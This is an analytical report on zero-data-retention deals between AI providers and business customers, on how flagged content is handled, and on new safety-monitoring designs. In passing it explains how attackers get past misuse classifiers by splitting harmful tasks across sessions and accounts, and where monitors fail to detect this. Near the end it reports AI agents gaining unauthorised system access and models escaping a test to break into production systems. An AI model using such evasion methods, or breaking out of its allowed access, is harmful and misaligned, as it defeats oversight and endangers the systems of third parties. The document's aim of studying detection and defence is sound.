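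Health records make the controller role harder still, because the GDPR gives them extra protection and a company cannot justify using them by its legitimate interests alone. The standard addenda are not written for such data. Anthropic lists "None" under special categories of personal data, which include health records, and OpenAI writes that it does not intend to receive sensitive data unless a user unexpectedly includes it. A European hospital should have this wording changed before it sends patient records to either company.

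### Notice and appeals

Customers usually hear about a flag only if the provider decides to act on it. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed enough abusive behaviour to pass a threshold. The customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access, except in severe or recurring cases. OpenAI may notify a customer of enforcement and give its reasons, but does not promise to. Under its contract terms, Anthropic makes a reasonable effort to give notice of a suspension but has no duty to report a flag.

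A flagged request can be hard for a customer to explain under ZDR. If the bank chose to keep few records, the provider may hold the only copy of the analyst's question. None of the three companies guarantees in its published rules that the customer can see the flagged text before responding. The bank should therefore ask for the request's time and ID, which could at least help it find the employee who sent the request.

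OpenAI accepts appeals by email and reverses an enforcement action if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic also lets banned users appeal, and reported about 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned decisions for the second half of 2025. That rate of roughly 3% doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because reviewers can repeat a classifier's mistake and some wrongly banned users never appeal. The figures also don't separate ZDR customers from the much larger number of ordinary users.

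These appeal procedures concern penalties, but a customer can have its text stored and read without being penalized. If a reviewer clears the analyst's question, the bank has no penalty to appeal, although a copy of the question may remain. Even a successful appeal does not guarantee deletion. OpenAI promises to reverse the enforcement action but does not mention the stored content.

### Outside audits

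Customers can use audits to check promises about who reads flagged content, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers unlimited audit access. Outside auditors examine Anthropic every year, and customers can request their reports. These audits generally test whether security controls work, so the reports may not show whether anyone read a particular bank's content. To find out, a bank has to request its own audit or, if it is eligible, the access logs for Covered Models.

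OpenAI permits customer audits where data protection law requires them, no more than once a year and at the customer's expense. The audit must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI is following the addendum. Where the law allows, OpenAI may instead provide a summary of existing audit reports. That summary is unlikely to show how many flagged exchanges went to TaskUs or how long the reviews took.

The dispute over whether the provider is a processor or a controller also affects these audit rights. Article 28 requires processors to allow audits, and both addenda are written for data that the provider handles as a processor. If a provider successfully argued that it was a controller for flagged content, it could also argue that the customer had no right to audit how its staff read that content.

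## What investigators can learn from flagged content alone

A reviewer can often judge from one flagged exchange whether it breaks the usage policy. But to investigate an organised campaign, investigators need a first lead, the activity around it, links between the accounts involved, some idea of the campaign's scale and victims, and enough evidence to justify a ban or a report to the authorities.

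If an account has zero data retention (ZDR) with an exception for flagged content, investigators can read only the exchanges that classifiers flagged. They may also have classifier results, account details and usage statistics. These records can provide a good first lead and sometimes enough evidence for a ban. They are much weaker evidence of a campaign's scale, and investigators who rely on them can miss a careful attacker altogether.

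### A campaign of 200 requests

Suppose an attacker uses a model to help plan break-ins and sends it 200 requests, each with an independent 2% chance of triggering a flag. The chance of at least one flag is:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

The provider will therefore almost certainly get a first lead, but it should expect only about 4 of the 200 requests to be flagged. Under ZDR, it won't have the other 196.

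How much investigators can read also depends on how much text the provider stores with each flag. Suppose the attacker works in 20 sessions of 10 requests. The chance that a session contains at least one flag is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. If the provider keeps every session with a flag in full, it will keep an average of three or four sessions, or about 37 requests. If it stores only each flagged request and the earlier conversation sent with it, investigators can read those sessions only up to the last flag.

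| What the provider keeps | Requests that investigators can read, on average |
|---|---|
| Each flagged request, without the earlier conversation | 4 |
| Each flagged request and the earlier conversation sent with it | 21 |
| Every 10-request session that contains a flag | 37 |
| All traffic | 200 |

The first flag can also come late. The chance that at least one request has been flagged doesn't pass 50% until the 35th request, and by then the attacker may have finished choosing targets.

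If the attacker uses a different account for each session, on average fewer than 4 of the 20 accounts will have any flags. Reviewers would see a few apparently unrelated customers, most with a single odd request. A provider that flags 5,000 requests a day would flag 100,000 during a 20-day campaign, and only about 4 of those would come from this attacker. Even if reviewers banned every account with a confirmed flag, the attacker would have about 16 left.

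The 98% figure also depends on each request being flagged independently of the others. But one person or program words all the requests in a campaign, so a style that gets one past a classifier will probably get others past too. Suppose half of all campaigns are careless, with a 4% chance of a flag on each request, and half are careful, with no chance of one. The average is still 2%, but the provider now detects only about half of the campaigns and keeps about eight requests from each of those.

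An attacker whose requests all look like ordinary work may still trigger a flag by accident. If classifiers flag 0.05% of ordinary requests, the chance of at least one flag in 200 requests is just under 10%. The flagged request would look harmless to a reviewer, who would probably clear it as a false alarm.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that serious misuse often looks harmless one request at a time. Anthropic writes that it can detect state espionage and data extortion only when its classifiers examine many requests together. OpenAI gives examples of people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

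Several cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) support this argument. The September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a China-based studio used Claude to run dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and nobody could have seen the deception or the payment scheme from a single exchange.

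In another case, a Russian procurement manager used Claude to get around European trade controls. The manager asked for help with price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, which any purchasing department might need.

Some attackers deliberately split up their work. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions. A weapons-engineering group in Yemen also divided its work so that no single session revealed its purpose.

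Classifiers are most likely to flag the requests that the provider also blocks, so flagged-content records contain an attacker's failed attempts but omit many of the successful ones. Investigators could learn a lot about what the attacker wanted but little about how much the model helped.

### Where first leads come from

A single flag can be useful to investigators. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilian researchers would do the work at a military institute. Anthropic found this combination worrying enough to open an investigation, even though its classifier appeared to have blocked all the related exchanges. Without the text, the classifier result would probably not have revealed the military connection.

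Anthropic traced the request to a platform that provided AI models to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a ZDR service to hide the content. This is the only case study in the September report in which Anthropic mentions zero retention.

The platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside the ZDR service, where they discussed their customers and built software that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't specify which records it relied on, but much of what it learned about the platform probably came from those accounts. If the developers had done all their work under ZDR, Anthropic might have had only the text of a few blocked requests. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator regained access within days, and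 the platform's users continued to reach Claude through companies with ZDR.

Many investigations start without a flag. A tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led Anthropic to an influence operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to another in Kenya. After a tip, investigators need to see what the account has been doing. If the account has zero data retention (ZDR) and no classifier has flagged it, they have no past text to review.

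Providers can also find leads by searching stored traffic for a pattern they have just learned about. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, some of which could have had harmful uses. Investigators could not have run this search on flagged content alone. But most of the projects were ordinary civilian science, so the search also exposed legitimate research to scrutiny.

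Classifiers will not flag some dangerous work because developers have not designed them to detect it. In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the work through. It is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were designing new compounds that could have become either medicines or poisons.

### Surrounding activity, scale and victims

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a 2025 operation in which Anthropic estimates AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers used separate software to split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence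 from different sessions.

Help Net Security described a larger operation against roughly 50 organisations. Its Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them university students, ran several projects at once, including break-ins, malware development and a search for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic established that they had taken student data from an education company, reached a retailer's internal systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency.

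Anthropic does not disclose what first drew its attention to this group, which records it used, or whether any of the accounts had ZDR. The case therefore can't show that zero retention hid the operation or would have hidden it. But it does show how much investigators may need to find out, because listing 50 targets and working out which of them lost data requires knowing about a large part of the attackers' activity, including failed attempts.

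A single flagged record could sometimes reveal a lot about an operation. The group saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions to resume work in a new session. If a classifier flagged a request that included one of those files, the stored copy could identify dozens of targets. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers had Claude write up the whole operation, including the credentials they had stolen. A record of that request would have been more useful to an investigator than records of a hundred routine scanning requests, but investigators can't count on a classifier to flag the most revealing requests.

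The attackers in all the hacking cases in the September report used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. If these operations had run on ZDR accounts, the 30-day retention rule for Covered Models would therefore not have applied to them, but the older exception for flagged content would have.

### Stolen customer keys

Misuse can come from an innocent company's account if someone steals its API keys. In several operations in the September report, attackers used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. One attacker, who targeted European political parties and media, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests with the owners' traffic. The attacker broke into at least 14 of the campaign's 42 known targets. In a separate operation, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

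Anthropic doesn't say whether any of these stolen keys belonged to customers with ZDR. If one did, ZDR would also have covered the thief's requests, because the provider applies it to the account and can't tell who is using the key.

Suppose a thief steals the bank's key and sends 200 requests, of which classifiers flag 4. A reviewer sees that the four are about breaking into computer systems and apparently come from a bank. The sender might be a thief, a dishonest employee or the bank's own security team testing its defences. The bank's ordinary requests would help the reviewer tell which, because a thief would probably write differently, use different software or work on unrelated subjects. Under ZDR, the provider has kept almost none of those ordinary requests.

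Anthropic argues that stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Investigators need to know what normal use looks like before they can recognise a change, and flagged content is by definition unusual. Usage statistics could partly solve the problem. For example, if a bank's traffic suddenly doubled at three in the morning, the provider could warn the bank without reading any content.

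### Evidence for a ban or a report

A provider needs less evidence to ban an account than to explain a whole campaign. One flagged exchange may be enough for a ban if it clearly breaks the usage policy. Sometimes the provider doesn't need to prove misuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases because the researchers were using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't have to prove what they intended.

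Flagged content can also help identify the person responsible. In another case, a user in China built software for choosing which radars and air-defence sites to jam or attack. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese military research institutions with the help of account metadata and content that its safeguards had flagged. Investigators would have similar evidence under ZDR, but Anthropic probably had more than the flagged exchanges in this case, because it recovered enough of the user's conversations to count mentions of particular weapons.

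Warning victims requires more detail. After stopping a group of data thieves, Anthropic contacted the affected organisations and government authorities. In the 200-request example, the four flagged requests might name four victims but not dozens of others. They might also show that an attacker planned to steal a database, but not whether the theft succeeded.

Missing context can also hurt innocent customers. A security consultant may have a client's written permission to attack its systems, but may have mentioned it only in a session that no classifier flagged. If the provider kept only the attack requests, the consultant looks guilty. A fair investigator would ask for an explanation before imposing a ban, but the consultant, like other ZDR customers, may not have kept the conversation either.

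### Research on detection across requests

Researchers have tested how much detection improves when a monitor can analyze several requests together. Most of these studies involve decomposition attacks, in which an attacker splits a harmful task into smaller, innocent-looking questions and then combines the answers.

Such attacks can be effective. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote biology questions that well-protected models normally refuse. When they asked GPT-5 directly, they got the right answer to only 1.3%. When a weaker model split the questions into parts, sent these to GPT-5 and combined its answers, the success rate rose to about 51%.

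The same study measured how well classifiers could recognise the smaller questions, using AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. An ordinary safety classifier scored 0.60 when it judged the questions one at a time. After the researchers trained it on examples of the same attack, it scored 0.76.

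They then judged users instead of single prompts. For each user, they selected up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of 10 to 400 and had a model read them together. The score rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of two models but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller one, so the benefit depends heavily on which model reads the prompts.

This result partly supports keeping flagged content, because the monitor improved without seeing a user's full history. But the method kept each user's most suspicious prompts even if none of them would have triggered a flag. An exception with a fixed threshold might keep nothing from the same user. When attackers mixed in many harmless prompts, the monitor also misclassified many more innocent users.

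The 2026 study by Brown and colleagues covered attacks spread over several accounts. A weak model supervised agents running on a stronger model. Each agent saw only its own small tasks, which the supervisor described as ordinary engineering. The weak model could not solve any of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises alone, but with the agents it solved 37–40% of them. A standard monitor, which reads one agent's work at a time, caught nearly all attacks that stayed in one conversation but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

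The researchers built a second monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and adds up the highest scores in each group. If the total is high enough, a language model reads the suspicious requests together and checks whether they belong to one attack. Several mildly suspicious requests can trigger a review even if none would have done so alone. Under a flagged-content exception, the provider would already have discarded those requests.

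The new monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. They tested it with up to 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and a real provider likely has far more, so the benefit in practice could be smaller.

An attack can leave very few traces. The test set in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) contains 26 attacks made up of 109 messages, scattered among about 1,100 sessions. That is roughly four messages per attack, so a classifier that missed half of them would leave an investigator with about two.

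Storing more text is not always enough to detect misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding about an AI agent that hid an unauthorised task across several proposed code changes. Monitors given more of the history still missed the task, but one that tracked how suspicion built up over time caught it. A provider that stores everything but analyses each exchange separately may therefore gain little.

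### Records that could fill the gaps

Defenders of zero retention can reply that investigators don't need the full text if they have other records. A provider can store classifier results and metadata under ZDR, and these may be enough to link accounts. Anthropic already uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find networks of fake accounts that resell access to Claude or collect its answers to train rival models. It attributed the largest such campaign, which used more than 3,500 accounts at its peak, to Alibaba. But Anthropic also read some of the content in these cases, so they don't prove that metadata alone would have been enough.

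Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a more detailed record that contains no prompts or answers. Experts first list the components that an attacker would need for each kind of attack. For phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords, the list might include a fake login page and code for sending email. After each session, the system records which components the user obtained, with a 1 for each one present and a 0 for each one absent. It then combines the sessions:

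inventory = session 1 OR session 2 OR … OR session n

Once any session supplies a component, that component stays in the inventory. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for one attack. Suppose an attack needs five components and the threshold is 60%. A user who obtains one component in session 3, another in session 40 and a third in session 90 triggers a flag in session 90, even if the provider has already deleted the text of the first two sessions. Harmless sessions don't change the inventory, so an attacker can't avoid a flag by sending more of them.

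Investigators have good reason to look for attacks that spread a harmful task over several prompts. Isak and Dressman tried two harmful tasks on nine models. Attackers succeeded in 18.7% of attempts when they put everything in one prompt, 26% when they spread the task over one conversation, and 37.4% when they used separate sessions. Some models resisted equally well in all three conditions.

A permanent inventory could wrongly flag large business customers. A software company might legitimately build login pages, email tools and message templates in the same year, and if its employees shared one user ID, the system could eventually flag them all. The experts also have to know in advance what to look for. If they discover a new kind of attack in June, they can't check May's sessions for it once the text is gone.

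The proposed system follows a single user ID, so an attacker could avoid it by opening more accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring across requests either misses misuse or blocks too many legitimate users unless it can reliably link identities. This problem affects full retention as well as ZDR, because storing every request doesn't reveal which accounts belong to the same person.

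A provider can also use a flag to start closer monitoring. If it kept everything an account sent from its first flag onwards, it would keep on average about 152 of the 200 requests in the earlier example, instead of 4. It would store nothing extra from customers who never triggered a flag. But if the attacker spread the requests over 20 accounts, the provider would keep only about 21.

Closer monitoring after every flag would also effectively end ZDR for large customers. A bank that sends 20,000 requests a day could get about ten flags a day, as in the earlier example, so the provider would start storing all the bank's traffic within a day and might never stop. Waiting for a reviewer to confirm a flag would avoid most of this storage, but an attacker could continue unrecorded until then.

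Customers can also keep their own logs, and OpenAI's approach already depends on them. A bank, for example, also knows which employee sent each request and what that person's job is. OpenAI lets customers share relevant content with it.

These logs are less useful when someone steals the bank's key. The thief can send requests directly to the provider without going through the bank's software, so the bank's logs may not contain them. The provider's usage records would show that the requests took place, but under ZDR neither company would have the text of any requests that classifiers did not flag.

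Customers also see only their own part of a campaign. If an attacker used keys from 20 companies and sent 10 requests with each, no company could find more than 10 of the 200 requests, even with perfect logs. Someone would still have to connect the 20 cases, and normally only the provider deals with all 20 companies.

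## Keeping all traffic for 30 days, or keeping it with the customer

To see a whole campaign, a provider needs the requests its classifiers passed as well as those they flagged. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic to its most capable models. When customers objected, it built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets them keep the records in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) is similar.

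### The 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule, which took effect on 9 June, affected only customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because Anthropic could already store text from consumers and from businesses on ordinary terms.

On Anthropic's own API, an administrator can turn on retention for just one workspace, a subdivision of the company's account, and leave ZDR in place in the others. A bank could give its software engineers a workspace with Claude Fable 5 and 30-day storage, and keep its loan analysts on older models under ZDR. If an analyst's software called Fable 5, the API would return an error. In Microsoft Foundry, the setting covers a whole Azure subscription, so a ZDR customer needs a second subscription to use models that require retention.

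Amazon's customers also complained that the models launched on Bedrock on condition that AWS share customers' prompts with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, wrote that AWS had given up its neutrality and become "a passthrough". Three days later the models were no longer available. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic asked AWS on 12 June to cut off all users, citing an American export control directive. Customers who had already switched on data sharing still had it enabled after losing access to the models, and InfoQ advised them to turn it off again.

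Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. In its risk report, quoted by Metz, it called the danger to its business especially serious "if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and when it previewed PSP on 19 August, it pointed out that some "recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content. It presented PSP as a way to keep offering ZDR. Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September after working on the design with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's preview is very unlikely to have prompted the project, though it may have affected the timing.

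Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security pointed out that the company argues only for storing data "for a meaningful period of time". Two cases in Anthropic's September threat report give the figure some support. One attacker used stolen keys for a month, and another group used a single key for about three weeks. A month of traffic would contain most of either operation, but a patient attacker could take longer.

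### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS entered public beta on 23 November, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it privately. Until it was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers plain ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and on Bedrock this exception runs to 31 December. Some companies could therefore use these models for up to four months without the monitoring across requests that Anthropic considered necessary. Large, vetted companies are unlikely to plan cyberattacks, but thieves steal their API keys. Anthropic evidently judged the risk tolerable for a while.

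Suppose the bank sets up EFS and its analyst asks Claude Fable 5.2 how a borrower might hide assets from a lender. Classifiers check the exchange as it happens, as they would under the older ZDR. Afterwards the system writes an encrypted record to the bank's own cloud storage and promptly deletes the temporary copy. Anthropic calls these records "Sealed Safety Data". According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), they can include the prompt, the response and the model's reasoning. The customer's staff cannot read them directly.

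The bank owns the file but can't simply open it, because a record of everything employees ask an AI model would tempt a curious administrator, and some of it may be privileged or inside information that most of the bank's staff must not see.

The bank also holds the encryption key. It creates the key in its cloud provider's key service and then gives Anthropic access, as Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* describes for Amazon's service. The bank can withdraw that access later. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate choices, so a law firm worried only about strangers reading its files could turn off human review and change nothing else.

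Software then scans the stored records for patterns. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, described "occasional 15-minute scans" to Metz, which could mean that each scan lasts 15 minutes or that scans run 15 minutes apart. If they run 15 minutes apart, an AI agent making two requests a second could send 1,800 requests between scans. The ordinary classifiers would still block whatever they recognised in the meantime, but the scan can only detect an attack after some of it has happened.

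Customers using Covered Models under EFS must keep prompts and responses for 30 days. The scans cover a "rolling window" of traffic, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the window's length. Help Net Security pointed out that the length matters when an attacker spaces out the work. Keeping records for 30 days helps little if each scan covers only a week. If someone sends one step of an attack every eight days, a seven-day window never contains more than one step, while a 30-day window can contain four.

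On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its environment, as Help Net Security reported at the launch. Support for Microsoft Foundry is still to come.

EFS also removes some features. On Anthropic's platform, it covers the Messages API, the main way to send prompts to Claude, but not uploaded files. The batch service rejects new jobs, and Claude Managed Agents, which runs agents on Anthropic's servers, does not start sessions. With a Covered Model, a customer that uses its own key also loses structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed data format. A company that runs overnight batches would have to rebuild them or keep them in a workspace outside EFS, but it can't leave ZDR by accident because the service rejects the jobs.

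### What an alert contains

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer can collect from its cloud storage or through an API. According to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, a case contains harm categories, its status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. This is consistent with both Metz's statement that customers get "details about the related transcript data" and Help Net Security's report that the cases contain neither prompts nor responses, because the IDs identify transcripts without including their text.

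So the bank's security team might learn that three conversations on Tuesday look like parts of a break-in, but would have to read them elsewhere. Abdullahi writes that the team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. But if staff can't read the sealed records directly, they must either match the IDs to the bank's own logs or use a controlled tool that opens the records. Neither Abdullahi nor Exame explains which. The bank should find out before it relies on EFS, especially if it keeps few logs, because it could otherwise receive alerts it can't investigate.

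Accounts of what Anthropic receives have also changed. In September the company said flags went directly to the customer. In November Turow said Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic receives no text under either, but a customer who took the first to mean that Anthropic would never learn of a flag was mistaken. Anthropic could know that the bank had six hacking alerts in a week without knowing what anyone had typed.

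### Whether the two-year exception still applies

Under older ZDR agreements, Anthropic may keep a flagged chat or session for up to two years. Its API retention documentation is unclear about whether this still applies under EFS.

Anthropic's wording suggests that the exception for flagged content applies to EFS too. Anthropic lists EFS as one of three data arrangements and calls it "EFS ZDR". The exception appears under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement" and applies "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place", with no exemption for EFS. Other evidence points the other way. Anthropic lists flagged content among the things that Legacy ZDR and the health-data arrangement do not cover, but the same page has no such list for EFS. The page also says that "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic. One customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement expects its own clients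 to use the models "without the model provider retaining their data".

The answer may depend on when the flag occurs. If a classifier flags the analyst's question while Claude is answering, Anthropic's systems still have the text in memory and could keep a copy. If a scan flags it the next day as part of a pattern, the text is already in the bank's storage, and Anthropic would have to copy it back, which would contradict Turow's statement that Anthropic has no access. The exception could therefore still apply to the first kind of flag, while for the second Anthropic would have no text to keep. This is the most natural reading of the statements together, but it means Anthropic could hold a wrongly flagged question for two years while the bank believes everything is in its own account. The bank should ask for a sentence in its contract saying whether this can happen.

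### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide for business customers by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI's documentation now describes "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" as an option alongside ordinary ZDR. Customers who use it must set up storage that they control and meet further technical and operational requirements.

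With customer-controlled storage, the analyst's question would stay on the bank's infrastructure, where automated systems could analyze it together with related requests. If they found a pattern, the bank would get what OpenAI calls a full alert, while OpenAI would see only the category and severity of the suspected activity. OpenAI could use this information to decide whether to act against the bank, and the bank could choose to share the text to appeal or help with an investigation. Images that may show child sexual abuse remain an exception, as they are under ordinary ZDR.

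OpenAI could thus suspend a customer without any of its staff having read the evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted at the time of the preview that the company had given few details about how PSP would handle false positives. An innocent customer can correct a mistake only by giving up some of the privacy that PSP is meant to protect. A law firm might need its client's permission to do so.

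Sanchit Vir Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, told CBINEWS that such a system is perfectly feasible but that verification is the hard part. A customer cannot easily confirm that the monitoring software sends OpenAI only a category and a severity, and OpenAI cannot confirm a customer's explanation of an alert without seeing the text.

### Why the scanning software has to read the text

Encryption protects stored records from anyone without the key, but the monitoring software still has to decrypt each record and read it in memory, wherever the record is stored. A classifier can't classify a conversation as being about a break-in or a loan without its text.

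A customer-held key is therefore a weaker safeguard than the phrase suggests. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes an arrangement in which the customer controls the key, Anthropic uses it, and the customer's cloud provider logs each use. The bank could see from that log that software used its key at 14:15 to open certain files, but not what the software did with the text afterwards. The bank can cut off access, but while the monitoring runs it has to trust the software and whoever controls it.

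Storing less than the full text would reduce the exposure. For example, a provider could keep only a list of suspicious features from each session, as Isak and Dressman propose. But a system can't detect behaviour over time without keeping some information, as Gogia told CBINEWS, and software must process each conversation at least once to select what to keep. Data can also be processed while it stays encrypted, though neither company mentions this in its announcement.

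In related work, OpenAI has begun an alpha test, a very early trial, of what it calls private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from OpenAI even while a model processes them, Metz reports. It is too early for a bank to include private inference in its plans.

Metz doesn't describe OpenAI's method, but hardware for this purpose is already on sale. Axoflow, a security company, explains that some recent processors keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside an isolated area that even the cloud operator can't read. The customer's software can check cryptographically what is running there before it sends anything. If OpenAI used such hardware, it would have to run its safety classifiers inside the isolated area too, because they couldn't read the prompts from outside it. Software would still read every prompt, but the customer would have better evidence that nothing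 else did.

### The designs compared

The table uses the earlier example of 200 requests, each with a 2% chance of being flagged, and assumes they all come from one customer within 30 days.

| Design | Text of the campaign that survives | Who at the provider may read it | Work and cost for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's flagged-content exception | About 4 to 37 requests | Reviewers; Anthropic doesn't specify which | Almost none |
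| 30-day storage by Anthropic | All 200 | A small set of approved reviewers | Turning on retention, notifying clients, amending contracts |
| EFS with customer-owned storage | All 200, held by the customer | Nobody, unless the two-year exception applies | Setting up storage and keys, handling alerts, paying cloud fees |
| PSP with customer-controlled storage | Whatever OpenAI requires the customer to keep | Nobody, except possible child abuse images | Setting up storage, meeting further requirements, handling alerts |

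EFS and 30-day storage by Anthropic preserve the same text, far more than the flagged-content exception does, and they also expose more. Under the exception, the provider keeps no lasting copy of an ordinary request, while EFS keeps a copy of every request for a month. The bank holds that copy, but a court might order the bank to produce it, and hackers who got into the bank's cloud account could try to unlock it. EFS does less for customers who wanted ZDR so that no record would exist than for those who simply didn't want outsiders to have one.

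Storing the records is cheap. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, and Turow expects the cloud fees to be "immaterial". As a rough estimate, if the bank sends 20,000 requests a day and each record takes up 100 kilobytes, a month of records comes to 60 gigabytes. At 2 or 3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost less than $2. Agents that resend very long conversations could make each record 40 times as large, but the bill would still be under $100. Reading the records could cost more than storing them, because cloud companies charge for data that leaves their systems and a scanner might read the same records many times.

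Staff time is likely to be the larger expense. Help Net Security wrote that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. If EFS raised five alerts a week and each took three hours to investigate, the bank would need 15 hours a week from people who understand both computer security and the bank's business. Large banks have such people and already monitor their own employees. A software company with 30 employees may not have them, and might find it convenient to have a reviewer at Anthropic.

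EFS is weaker than central storage against attackers who use several companies' accounts. The attacker in the earlier example sent 10 requests with each of 20 companies' keys. If Anthropic stored all 200 requests itself, it could compare them and notice that they were aimed at the same targets. Under EFS, the requests are in 20 separate cloud accounts. Anthropic can compare alerts, but if 10 requests are too few to trigger one, it may have none to compare. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built for distributed attacks needs a common place to compare requests from different accounts. Anthropic says that detection depends on correlating data "across time and accounts". EFS can clearly do this for one customer's accounts. Whether it can do so across customers depends on how much the monitoring metadata reveals, and revealing more makes the system less private.

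Central storage has a milder version of this problem now that AWS no longer shares Covered Model traffic from Bedrock with Anthropic.

### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Both designs rely on the customer to investigate, so they are weakest when the customer is the culprit. A criminal group could set up a company and apply for EFS. Anthropic and OpenAI accept only eligible customers, which should keep out most such groups, but the platform that served life scientists in unsupported countries reached Claude through a ZDR service.

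Suppose the group passes the checks and uses Claude to plan break-ins. The scan detects a pattern and creates a Safety Case, which shows the group that it has been flagged, why, and for which conversations. The group can then claim that its staff were testing a client's defences with permission. Anthropic has an alert indicating misuse, but no conversation text to check the claim against.

Anthropic can still ask for the transcripts and treat a refusal as a reason to suspend the account. It can also count alerts, since a customer with a new alert every few days is more suspicious than a customer with one, even if each has an innocent explanation. These measures might well stop the group from using Claude, but they would do little to identify the victims, because someone who needs to warn 50 organisations can't get their names from a harm category.

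The group could also destroy the records, because it controls the storage account and the key. If it withdrew the key, the scans would fail, and Anthropic could refuse further requests, as it already does when a workspace's retention settings don't meet the rule for Covered Models. Deleting old records is harder to prevent. Cloud companies offer write-once storage, which stops even an administrator from deleting a file before a set date, and a provider could require customers to use it as a condition of access. The provider could also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of every record. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the text, but it wouldn't match if the customer later handed over an altered version.

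A dishonest administrator inside an honest company is easier to deal with. The records are sealed, so the administrator can't search them for incriminating conversations. But a Safety Case lists the IDs of those conversations, so anyone who can both see the alerts and delete files knows what to delete. The bank should therefore send alerts to one team, give another control of the storage, and keep the audit log where neither can change it. Anthropic's copy of the alert also helps, since the administrator can't delete it.

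The flagged-content exception works better when the customer is the one at fault. Anthropic holds only a few requests under it, but the customer isn't told about the flag and can't erase the copies. If the two-year exception does apply under EFS, Anthropic would still have this evidence even if the customer deleted everything else. There is a decent safety argument for that, though customers could fairly object that nobody had explained it to them.

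### Whether an alert and the customer's records are enough

Anthropic and OpenAI now give similar answers to this question, though their answers used to differ more. In June Anthropic wanted approved reviewers to be able to read flagged content. By September it accepted that the customer's own staff could confirm real misuse and clear false alarms.

The case for letting the customer investigate is strong if the customer is honest. The bank knows which employee works on which loan and can ask that employee about it. Gogia argued that security teams have worked with indirect indicators for a generation without needing every underlying document. EFS can also record requests that the bank's ordinary logs miss. If a thief steals a key that belongs to an EFS workspace and sends requests straight to the provider, those requests should still produce sealed records.

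The customer is also the right party to tell when an AI agent misbehaves. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI announced a pause in developing its most powerful models after two unreleased models escaped a test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and it previewed PSP the next day. If an agent at the bank started probing other companies' servers, the bank would have good reason to stop it, and could do so faster than a reviewer at Anthropic who didn't know what the agent was for.

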